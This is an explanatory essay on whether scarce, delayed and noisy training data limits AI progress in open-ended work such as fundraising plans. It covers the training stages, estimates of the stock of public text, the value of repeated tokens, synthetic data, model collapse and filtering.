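# Scarce and noisy training data as a limit on AI in open-ended human work

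## The argument and the background it needs

Chatbots and similar artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their abilities from data. Programmers write a training procedure that finds patterns in examples. The resulting program, a language model, uses those patterns to compose a letter or solve an equation, rather than following rules that programmers wrote for each task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, describes these systems as learning from "very large training datasets".

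Some fields have plenty of such data. Programmers have put huge amounts of code online, and a computer can test a new program by running it. Mathematics has collections of problems with answer keys. Most other work is harder to learn from in this way. A legal strategy, building design or lesson plan can take many acceptable forms and has no answer key, and the people who judge it may disagree or have to wait a year to find out how well it worked. Some writers on AI conclude that progress on these open-ended tasks will lag behind progress in mathematics and code, or stop short of expert level. Judging that conclusion takes some knowledge of how training works and what developers mean by "data" at each stage.

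### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which training changes a little at a time to improve the model's performance on some measure. Each stage of training uses its own measure and needs its own kind of data.

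Pretraining comes first and uses ordinary text. The measure is how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next in the document. For a text of T tokens, the procedure lowers the quantity

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t),

which reaches zero only if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1. Nobody has to mark the text as good or bad, because the document itself supplies the answer at every position. So developers can use text in enormous quantities. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with all its training data, and they report up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, used about 12 trillion for a family of Japanese models, a total that includes a shorter follow-up stage aimed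 at answering questions and handling long documents. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, classes next-token prediction as a form of imitation, since it pushes a model towards recreating the patterns in text that people wrote.

After pretraining, a model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it on worked examples, each a request paired with a good response. The training measure is the same as before, applied to the response. Each example has a label, which is the answer or judgement that the training procedure treats as correct, whether or not it is. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on about 2.25 million such examples, some 72 per cent of them in mathematics, science or code. Other models wrote the responses for most of these examples, which makes them synthetic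 data, meaning training data that a model wrote or rewrote. For one collection of Python problems, the Olmo 3 team generated up to 16 responses per problem and kept those that passed a set of tests.

Many developers add a round of preference tuning, in which the label records only which of two responses is better. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 pairs for their reasoning model. In each pair, they labeled a large model's response as better than a much smaller model's because the large model was generally better, and nobody compared the two texts. Training of LLM-jp-4 ends with preference tuning.

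Olmo 3 and many other recent models then go through reinforcement learning (RL). The developer gives the model a task without showing it a good answer. The model makes several attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The verifier can be a test suite, an answer key, a person or another model, and its score is called the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls the reward "the source of the training signal".

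The Olmo 3 version of the method weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward for its group of attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries a programming problem eight times and three attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.375, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.625 and each failing one gets −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, and the team drops such groups from training. A task is therefore useful for practice only if the model sometimes but not always succeeds at it and the verifier can detect when it does.

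"Data" at this stage means tasks with a verifier attached, and the model produces the attempts itself. The training set for Olmo 3's reasoning models had 104,869 tasks. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs tests. For requests with explicit constraints, small programs check that the response meets every one. General chat makes up about a fifth of the tasks, and there the verifier is a model judge, a language model that scores another model's work. It gives a score between 0 and 1, with or without a reference answer. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is RL in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a matching answer or passing tests. An RL environment is a simulated workplace or set of tasks in which a model can make repeated, scored attempts.

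Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from pretraining bigger models with more data and computing power. A shortage of labels and verifiers therefore matters more than it did when developers relied mainly on scale.

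### The argument in four steps

1. A model becomes skilled at a task through examples of the task done well, or through scored practice at it.
2. Most human work supplies few of either.
3. What it does supply contains errors, and people judge the results slowly and by opinion.
4. Progress in that work should therefore run into a limit.

The first step follows closely from the stages of training, which are a model's only sources of skill before it goes into use. But it assumes that the examples or practice must concern the same task. If a model that practises programming also gets better at planning a campaign, a shortage of campaigns to learn from matters less. Toner raises two open questions about the near future of AI. One is how far such improvement will carry over from areas with automatic grading to other areas. The other, which bears on the second and third steps, is where developers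 can automatically grade hard problems beyond mathematics and coding.

The third step combines several problems that need separate treatment. A label can be wrong, a verdict can arrive late, and competent judges can disagree about the same piece of work. The damage from wrong labels also depends on how the errors arise. Random errors are independent from case to case. If each of n verdicts on a piece of work is off by a random amount of typical size σ, their average is off by roughly σ/√n, so a hundred verdicts cut the error to a tenth. But systematic errors recur in the same kind of case. If every judge overrates long documents by the same amount, the average of a hundred verdicts overrates them by that amount too.

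Toner distinguishes between tasks that have no single right answer and tasks that are hard to check. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but somebody has to run the experiment to learn it. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single correct version, but checking the constraints is easy. The argument requires that most open-ended work also be hard to check. For training, a task is verifiable if somebody can check its results quickly, cheaply and with little dispute. Verifiability is a matter of degree, and Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, and Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, each give a short list of the properties involved.

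### Two tasks for comparison

Suppose a charity that runs a night shelter needs a software function that takes a list of donations and returns the total each donor gave in a given year. The charity also needs a plan to raise £400,000 over the next twelve months. For the plan, it must decide which past donors to approach, which foundations to apply to, whether to hold an event and how to divide two employees' time among these tasks.

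Functions that add up records by name and date are common in published code, which contains the finished work itself. Pretraining data will also include plenty of text about fundraising, such as handbooks, advice columns and annual reports, but most real fundraising plans are in the files of the charities that wrote them. Even a published plan leaves out most of the work, such as the options the staff rejected, the telephone call that changed the director's mind about a donor, and what happened in the months after the board approved it.

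The accuracy of the labels differs as well. For the function, the label is a set of tests: an empty list, a refund, a gift dated 31 December. These can be faulty or incomplete, and a function that mishandles some case will pass if no test covers that case. But a programmer can inspect tests, and machines can weed them to some extent. When Ettinger and colleagues generated their own programming problems, they ran the tests against a model-written solution, kept the problems whose solution passed more than 80 per cent of them, and deleted the tests that failed. (A solution and a test can still share a mistake.)

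The right label for the fundraising plan is not obvious. One option is the money raised, but that depends on the economy, the charm of the person who made the calls and whether an elderly supporter died that year and left the shelter a house, as well as on the plan. Legacies would roughly average out across thousands of charities, but other distortions would remain. Well-known charities raise more money with any plan, so a model that learned from totals alone might copy the habits of famous organisations, whether or not those habits are useful. Another option is an experienced fundraiser's opinion, perhaps guided by a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. That opinion is available sooner, but it measures how good the plan looks to the person reading it.

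Testing the function takes seconds, costs almost nothing and gives everyone the same result. The charity's plan takes a year to show results, and the charity can try only one plan in that time. Even then, two sensible trustees may disagree about whether another plan would have raised more.

### Ceiling, delay and cost

The word "limit" in the fourth step can mean three things, which lead to very different forecasts. Let Q(m, t) be the best quality of work a developer can get from a model by date t after spending m.

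A ceiling exists if Q stays below some level, say that of a good professional fundraiser, no matter how much money is spent or how late the date. Imitation might produce one, since Toner writes that next-token prediction "naturally converges towards recreating human-level performance", whereas RL with automatic checks could go far beyond it. Systematic error might also produce one. If the readers who score fundraising plans all favour long ones, a model trained on their scores will learn to write long plans, and hiring more readers with the same taste won't correct this. Either ceiling is specific to a kind of data and method, so a developer who finds a better kind may get past it.

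When feedback is delayed, the model can still reach the level, but no sooner than a certain date, however much money is spent. Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on their larger model for 750 steps, and later extended the run to 2,300. The steps have to run in sequence because the model's new attempts depend on what it learned from earlier ones. If each step in training a fundraising model had to wait twelve months for donations to arrive, 750 steps would take 750 years. A developer would instead look for a faster way to judge the attempts, most likely a reader's opinion, and accept less trustworthy labels to save time.

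On the mildest reading, the limit is a matter of cost. Spending more does get AI to a given level sooner, but that level costs more to reach than it would in programming. Toner explains that where people must grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for, and that harder tasks need more specialised graders. An example with invented figures gives an idea of the scale. If a model made eight attempts at each of as many tasks as Olmo 3's reasoning models had in RL, and fundraisers were paid $100 an hour to spend half an hour grading each plan, one pass through the tasks would cost about $42 million. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their larger reasoning model at $2.75 million, so a project of that size could not afford the grading. A company building a leading system might be able to, since the *International AI Safety Report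 2026* puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The limit can be read as a ceiling, a delay or a cost, but in practice these readings overlap. A cost that nobody will pay looks like a ceiling, and paying for many trials at once can shorten a delay. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues for a version of the four steps in five premises, and expects delay and cost but rules out a ceiling. The distinction matters most to people who do the work. If there is a ceiling, experienced fundraisers keep the part of the job that AI can't do. If the limit is only a cost, AI reaches expert level first in open-ended work that is valuable enough to pay for the grading, and probably much later in work like planning a night shelter's fundraising.

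## How much human text exists and what repeating it is worth

Pretraining uses far more text than any later stage, so a general shortage of text would show up there first. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated how much text people have made public and when language models would use all of it. In a 2024 revision under the same title, they put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their 80 per cent interval for when models will have used all of it runs from 2026 to 2032.

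### Counting public text

Nobody can count the words on the web directly. Villalobos and colleagues started from the number of pages in Google's index, which they put at 250 billion. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most open collections of web text, gave them an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. A token takes up roughly four bytes, so

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

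Each of these inputs is uncertain, especially the page count, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The team ran the calculation over the whole range of plausible values and got a median of 510 trillion tokens.

They then adjusted the total for quality and repetition. Much web text is of too little use to train on, and they judged from other researchers' filtering experiments that developers could keep between 10 and 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model. That leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They also estimated that training on the same text more than once multiplies the useful amount by two to five. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion. The headline figure therefore already includes repetition, and the amount of distinct text is probably nearer 100 trillion tokens.

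In 2022 the same team estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text a few times did little harm. The estimate rose thirtyfold in two years, mostly because developers had learned to use text that the earlier estimate left out.

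Adding text from closed platforms and private messages to the public web brings the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay full use of the available text by only a year and a half. They also doubt that developers could use much of the added text, because it is private, probably of lower quality, and held by competing companies. Paying people to write more would also add little. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

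### How the forecast is turning out

To get a date, the team had to project demand as well. The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The team averaged this trend with a second projection, based on computing power. Training a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, the best model comes from using about 20 tokens per parameter, which means that

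D = √(20C/6).

The combined projection reaches the stock in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

Many developers deliberately depart from the 20-token rule. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train a small model on extra text, a practice known as overtraining. If it uses k times as many tokens per parameter, the formula becomes D = √(20kC/6), and training with the same computing budget takes √k times as much text. Overtraining by a factor of five therefore takes 2.2 times the text, and Villalobos and colleagues find that this would use up the stock sooner, in 2027. A factor of 100 takes ten times the text and would have exhausted the stock in 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of about ten.

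Published training datasets are still much smaller than the estimated stock of human text. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists about 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, released in 2023, and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, released in 2024. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, some of them synthetic. DeepSeek reports far more for its V4 models, "more than 32T" tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, a news report on the release, puts the larger model at 33 trillion. That is about a ninth of the estimated stock, or a third if the true stock is at the bottom of the interval.

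The largest published dataset in this group roughly doubled in the two years from Llama 3 to DeepSeek V4. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have multiplied it by nearly six. If datasets keep growing at the slower pace from 33 trillion tokens, they will reach 300 trillion around 2032. If growth returned to 2.4-fold a year, they would get there in about two and a half years. At the 3.7-fold annual growth reported on an undated Epoch AI trend page, they would get there in less than two years.

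Computing power leads to a similar conclusion. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the amount forecast for a run that uses the full stock of text. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years.

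These figures come only from developers who publish them. OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and someone may well have trained on more than 33 trillion tokens. Still, the early end of the forecast looks unlikely on the published evidence, while 2028 remains possible. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 estimate as predicting 2026, but that year is only the start of the estimate's interval. Growth may have slowed because good text is already getting harder to find or because developers prefer to spend on post-training, and the dataset sizes don't show which.

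Progress would not stop as soon as developers had used all the available text. They could still train larger models on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in computing before the gains level off. They also expect synthetic data and better use of existing text to sustain progress, though when they wrote, synthetic data had proved reliable only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and code.

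### The value of a repeated token

Four passes over a text take four times as much computing as one pass. To find out how much they are worth, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes. They assumed that every repeat is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. A text of U distinct tokens then counts as U on the first pass, (1 − δ)U on the next, (1 − δ)²U after that, and so on. Adding up the series, with a small approximation, gives

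D' = U + U·R*(1 − exp(−R/R*)).

Here D' is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* = (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the fraction of its value that text loses with each repeat. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at 15.39 from 182 training runs, so each repeat is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before.

Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens, which the team calls a realistic amount of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian text to have left after filtering one public web collection.

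- Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7U, or 370 million fresh tokens. The model processes 400 million, so little is lost.
- Forty passes (R = 39) are worth 15.2U, or 1.52 billion tokens, for the computing cost of 4 billion.
- With unlimited passes, the value approaches U(1 + R*) = 16.4U, or 1.64 billion tokens.

The evidence for the first few passes is good. In the team's largest direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of the same model after one pass over 178 billion. (Loss here is the quantity L from pretraining, measured on text that the developers kept out of the training data.)

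The upper limit is less certain. In the formula, extra passes eventually have no effect, but in practice they can make a model worse through overfitting, in which it memorises details of its training text that don't help with any other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, including runs of 44 passes, and left most such runs out of the fit because the formula cannot represent harm from repetition. They suspected that better regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a model from memorising, would prevent overfitting.

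### Later attempts to get more from the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that suspicion with 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many passes raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls parameters towards zero during training. For their largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size, larger models consistently did better.

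They also trained ensembles and averaged the predictions of the models in each one. The models in an ensemble differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Each happens to learn different patterns, so an ensemble can learn more from a text than one larger model can.

A loss of L corresponds to a perplexity of e^L, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The standard recipe reached a perplexity of about 43. Kim and colleagues estimated that a single model with strong weight decay would approach 31 as it grew, and that ensembles would approach 24 as both the number and size of their models grew. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 24. That estimate assumes infinite computing power, but the best ensemble they trained, made of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, already performed as well as the standard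 recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The standard recipe already repeats the data, so these gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a smaller model can retain most of the benefit. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on a mixture of the original text and text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

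Even so, the amount of distinct text matters. The same team's fitted curves level off at a perplexity of about 7 as the amount of text grows. With only 200 million tokens, the team estimates that perplexity would stop falling at 24, even with unlimited computing power.

Diffusion models at first seemed to push the limit much further. They learn by restoring tokens hidden at random, and because different tokens are hidden on every pass, the model has a new task each time it sees the same passage. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 to 100 million tokens and fitted the formula to both kinds. R* was about 500 for diffusion models, which makes 100 passes worth about 91U, against 16.4U with the original constant. In the 100-million-token runs, ordinary models were at their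 best after 50 passes and diffusion models after 500.

Much of this advantage depended on the usual weak weight decay, which Prabhudesai and colleagues had used for both kinds of model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the experiment with strong weight decay. At 257 million parameters, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 48 and the diffusion model 37 under weak decay, compared with 31 and 32 under strong decay. The remaining difference is negligible, given that the diffusion figure is only an upper bound. Hiding tokens still helped a little. Adding it to the training of ordinary, strongly regularized models improved them by as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

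Two studies from autumn 2026 reach different conclusions about heavy repetition, probably because their training recipes differ. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) matched each model that repeated its data with the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss in one pass. They could therefore measure the value of repeated tokens without assuming a formula like that of Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). A token on the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, but the value fell quickly after that. In models that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. The Muennighoff formula gives a figure of about 25.

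The best number of passes over a fixed text also fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong's fitted curves predict that, beyond a certain computing budget, the loss rises no matter how a developer divides the extra computing between a larger model and more passes.

But Chai and Xiong kept the same recipe throughout, while Baron and colleagues adjusted the settings as models and the number of passes grew. Under their fitted rule, weight decay should be about 2.5 times as large when the number of passes quadruples. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe with fixed settings reached a perplexity of about 28 and then got worse with more computing power. The adjusted recipe reached 26 with the same computing power and got below 25 with ten times as much, and adding more models to an ensemble kept improving the result.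 So at least some of the harm from repetition comes from the wrong settings, and a developer with enough computing power can avoid that part.

How much of this would carry over to a leading system is uncertain, because the experiments are small.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 10 million to 9 billion | 44 billion distinct tokens in the largest four-pass test |
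| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion distinct tokens |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 7 million to 2.5 billion | 25 to 100 million distinct tokens |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 to 400 million distinct tokens |
| Chai and Xiong | 23 to 361 million in the main tests | 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter |
| Baron and colleagues | 30 to 398 million | 25 to 400 million distinct tokens |

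By comparison, DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that their savings would persist with more text, but the curves are based on only four amounts of text. A leading system also costs so much to develop that few companies will want to train five copies for an ensemble. For general pretraining, then, a shortage of text mostly raises costs at first. Any later limit depends on the training recipe as well as the text, and nobody has found it at the scale of a leading system.

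### Fields with little text

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens covers text on every subject, so it is a poor guide to how much exists in any particular field. Another 100 trillion tokens of forum posts might improve a model's general command of language, but they would contain few plans for funding a night shelter. Specialised text like this is already scarce, whether or not developers ever use all public text. Reaching that global limit could still slow improvement in the general abilities that every field relies on.

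The small experiments are more relevant to these fields than to a leading general model, because a specialised collection may well hold only a few hundred million tokens. A developer would normally use it to train a model that already has general training. Kim and colleagues tried something close to this by giving a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens.

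The result is encouraging for anyone with a small collection, but it probably overstates the saving. The team had improved the settings for the small collection, while the model with 73 billion tokens used the original ones, which may explain some of the gap. The tests also had definite answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small collection of fundraising plans would teach a model to write good ones.

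Some specialised text may also lose value quickly when repeated. Chai and Xiong found that the more predictable a text is, the faster its value declines when a model trains on it again. They did not test professional documents, but applications to foundations tend to follow a template, so they could well show the same pattern.

Text from other fields can make up part of the shortage. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to ordinary text could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tasks that involved no programming. But text from other fields helps most with general skills, and a specialised field also has knowledge of its own. Repetition can't supply what nobody wrote down, such as the options a charity's staff rejected before settling on a plan.

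## Training on text written by models

A developer who is short of human-written text can have a model write additional text, and several teams now do this on a large scale. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. They generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The 8.2 trillion tokens described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) include reasoning exercises that models developed from existing documents, as well as text that models wrote on chosen topics. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic code reviews, rewritten programs and translations between programming languages, and *Motif 3* lists synthetic question-answer pairs.

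A model can write any amount of text, but unless it receives outside information while writing, that text can only restate what the model already learned, with some new mistakes. The value of each method therefore depends on the outside information it adds.

### Where new information comes from

In rephrasing, a developer gives a model a human-written document with an instruction, such as to rewrite it as a tutorial or a table, and trains on the result. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve such instructions, including one that turns a web page into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. The facts come from the page. The rewriting model can spell out steps that the page only implied, but it can fill gaps only from what it already learned, so rephrasing a fundraising handbook ten times won't recover a telephone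 call that the handbook left out.

Some synthetic text is based on very little source material. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters from keywords taken from web pages. The keywords gave the model little more than a topic, so the rest of the content came from its earlier training. Such text can still help a weaker model catch up with the one that wrote it, but it adds nothing new to what models have already learned.

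Another method is to generate problems with checkable answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a procedure for making them from research papers on the theory of machine learning. For each paper, the procedure maps which results the proofs depend on, selects the part around a central result, and turns it into a set of problems. At every step, one copy of a language model, Kimi K3, proposes something and another copy reviews it. The procedure then compares the reference answers with the theorem in the paper to catch any that contradict it. New information enters through the paper and again through this comparison. The reviewers add less, because they are copies of the model that made the proposals and may repeat its mistakes.

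*K2-Horizon* also turns technical documents into small simulators in which a model can experiment. One agent designs the possible actions, observations and scoring rules, and another writes the program. The program produces results that nobody wrote down in advance, but they are only as accurate as the agents' reading of the document.

A developer can also have a model attempt the same problem many times and keep the attempts that pass a filter, as the Olmo 3 team did with its Python problems. To measure how much the filter contributes, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model on 200,000 examples to estimate eigenvalues, numbers that ordinary software can calculate exactly from a square table of figures. The model's single best guess was within 1 per cent of the correct value for 20 per cent of the tables. When it produced 50 candidates for each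 table, at least one was that accurate for 60 per cent of the tables, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19 per cent. The model could therefore produce many more right answers than it could identify, so choosing which ones to keep required an outside check.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the danger of training models without any outside information widely known. The paper describes a loop in which a model trains on human text and writes a new dataset, the next model trains on that dataset and writes another, and so on. Rare cases disappear first. Later the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original text. The paper calls this model collapse.

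It can happen even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose that one fundraising plan in a collection of 1,000 relies on selling shares to local residents. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 plans. The chance that none of them uses the approach is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

If none of the training texts uses the approach, the next model isn't trained on it and can't bring it back. The chance that the approach has disappeared rises to about 73 per cent after five rounds. Real models also make errors, which later models learn.

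Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then had it write a replacement dataset of the same size for the next model. Later models predicted real articles less well. They wrote more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, and also some that the first model would never have produced. When the team kept a random 10 per cent of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

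Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained series of models with between 9 and 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each new synthetic dataset replaced the previous one, the loss rose from round to round. When they added each new dataset to everything they already had, it stayed level or fell. The larger quantity of text was not the whole reason, because a fully synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the loop stayed stable because the team kept the starting data, and not because people had written it.)

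A simple statistical model explains the difference. In this model, each round fits a straight-line relationship to data from the round before, and the error from the first round counts as 1.

- If new data replace old, every round adds the same error, and the total after n rounds is n.
- If all data stay, the batch that arrives in round i makes up only 1/i of the training set and adds an error of 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.
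- If the dataset grows but is entirely synthetic after the first round, round i adds 1/i. This sum has no upper limit, but it grows slowly.

After 100 rounds, the totals are 100, just under 1.64 and about 5.2. When the team kept the old data in its experiments with images of faces, errors still grew slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Reviews from 2026 are more pessimistic. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* accepts that enough human data prevents collapse, but warns that a small, fixed share may be too little and treats the amount needed as an open question. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* reaches a similar conclusion from earlier experiments with image models, in which only training loops with a large enough share of human data avoided collapse.

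Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that keep growing, while Feng and colleagues use the word whenever a model turns out worse than the one that wrote its training data. Others compare the result with training on the same amount of human text, and by that standard replacing even a little human text can count as harmful. But a developer who has run out of human text only needs to know whether synthetic text is better than adding nothing or training again on the same documents.

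### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of web and synthetic text in different mixtures. Training on web text rephrased by a model was no better than training on the web text itself. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with between a fifth and a tenth of the training. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 per cent.

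The textbook chapters did worse than the rephrased text. Training on them alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text, and in small runs the best share of textbook text in the training data was often below 5 per cent. Kang and colleagues see the pattern predicted by theories of model collapse in the results for textbook text but not in those for rephrased text. This is consistent with the difference in inputs, since the rephrasing model had a whole page to work from, while the model writing textbooks had little more than a topic.

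The savings may be smaller for a developer with good data. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may be one that filtering would also provide. They also tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so their results don't show what happens when later models rephrase pages that earlier ones wrote.

Niklaus and colleagues used filtered web text and still found a benefit from adding model-written text. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on twelve tests. The model trained on the best collection of ordinary web text scored 13.8, and one trained on an even mix of web text and mathematical rewrites scored 15.3. Training on tutorials alone gave a score of only 12.3, but mixing them with web text raised it to 14.3. Human text mattered most for everyday language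 and common sense, where rephrased text was consistently weaker.

In one series of tests by Niklaus and colleagues, the best share of synthetic text was between 60 and 80 per cent, about twice the figure from Kang and colleagues. Some of the gap probably comes from the different measures they used. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human text, which favours training on human text. Niklaus and colleagues used test questions, and they caution that rewriting pages as questions and answers may partly prepare a model for the test's format.

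When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web collection with rewritten low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Estimates of the stock of usable text assume that developers discard most of the web, and rephrasing could recover some of that material. Rephrasing also takes fairly little computation. They produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of processor time, using a rewriting model with only 1.7 billion parameters. In most of their comparisons, larger rewriting models brought little or no benefit.

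The boldest claim is that developers can train a model without ordinary web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a synthetic collection built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat the same model trained on web text by a wide margin. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained their own model on SYNTH, it scored 10.0, compared with 13.8 for the best web text. The tests and training recipes differed, so neither result refutes the other. Still, SYNTH's advantage disappeared under another team's recipe, so it is weak evidence that developers can do without web text.

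### What a filter adds

Suppose a model drafts 100 fundraising plans, of which 20 are good. A careful reader accepts 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones, and so keeps 18 good plans and 8 bad ones. About 69 per cent of the kept plans are good. A hasty reader also accepts 90 per cent of the good plans but lets through half of the bad ones. That leaves 18 good and 40 bad, so only 31 per cent of the kept plans are good. In general,

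share of good work kept = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b),

where g is the share of good drafts, a is the share of good drafts that the filter accepts and b is the share of bad drafts that it accepts. The filter multiplies the odds that a plan is good by a/b, which is 9 for the careful reader and 1.8 for the hasty one. If a equals b, the filter throws work away without improving what is left.

If the hasty reader's mistakes are random, more readings help. Keeping only plans that pass four independent hasty readings multiplies the odds that a kept plan is good by 1.8⁴, or about 10.5. This is slightly better than one careful reading, but it loses a third of the good plans. Extra readings don't remove systematic errors.

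Feng and colleagues worked out when a model can learn from imperfectly filtered answers. In an idealised case with two possible answers and unlimited data, the trained model gets everything right if the share of wrong drafts is below 1/(1 + b/a), the point at which half of the kept answers are wrong, and everything wrong if the share is above it. This threshold is 90 per cent for the careful filter and about 64 per cent for the hasty one, so if 80 per cent of drafts were wrong, only the careful filter would work.

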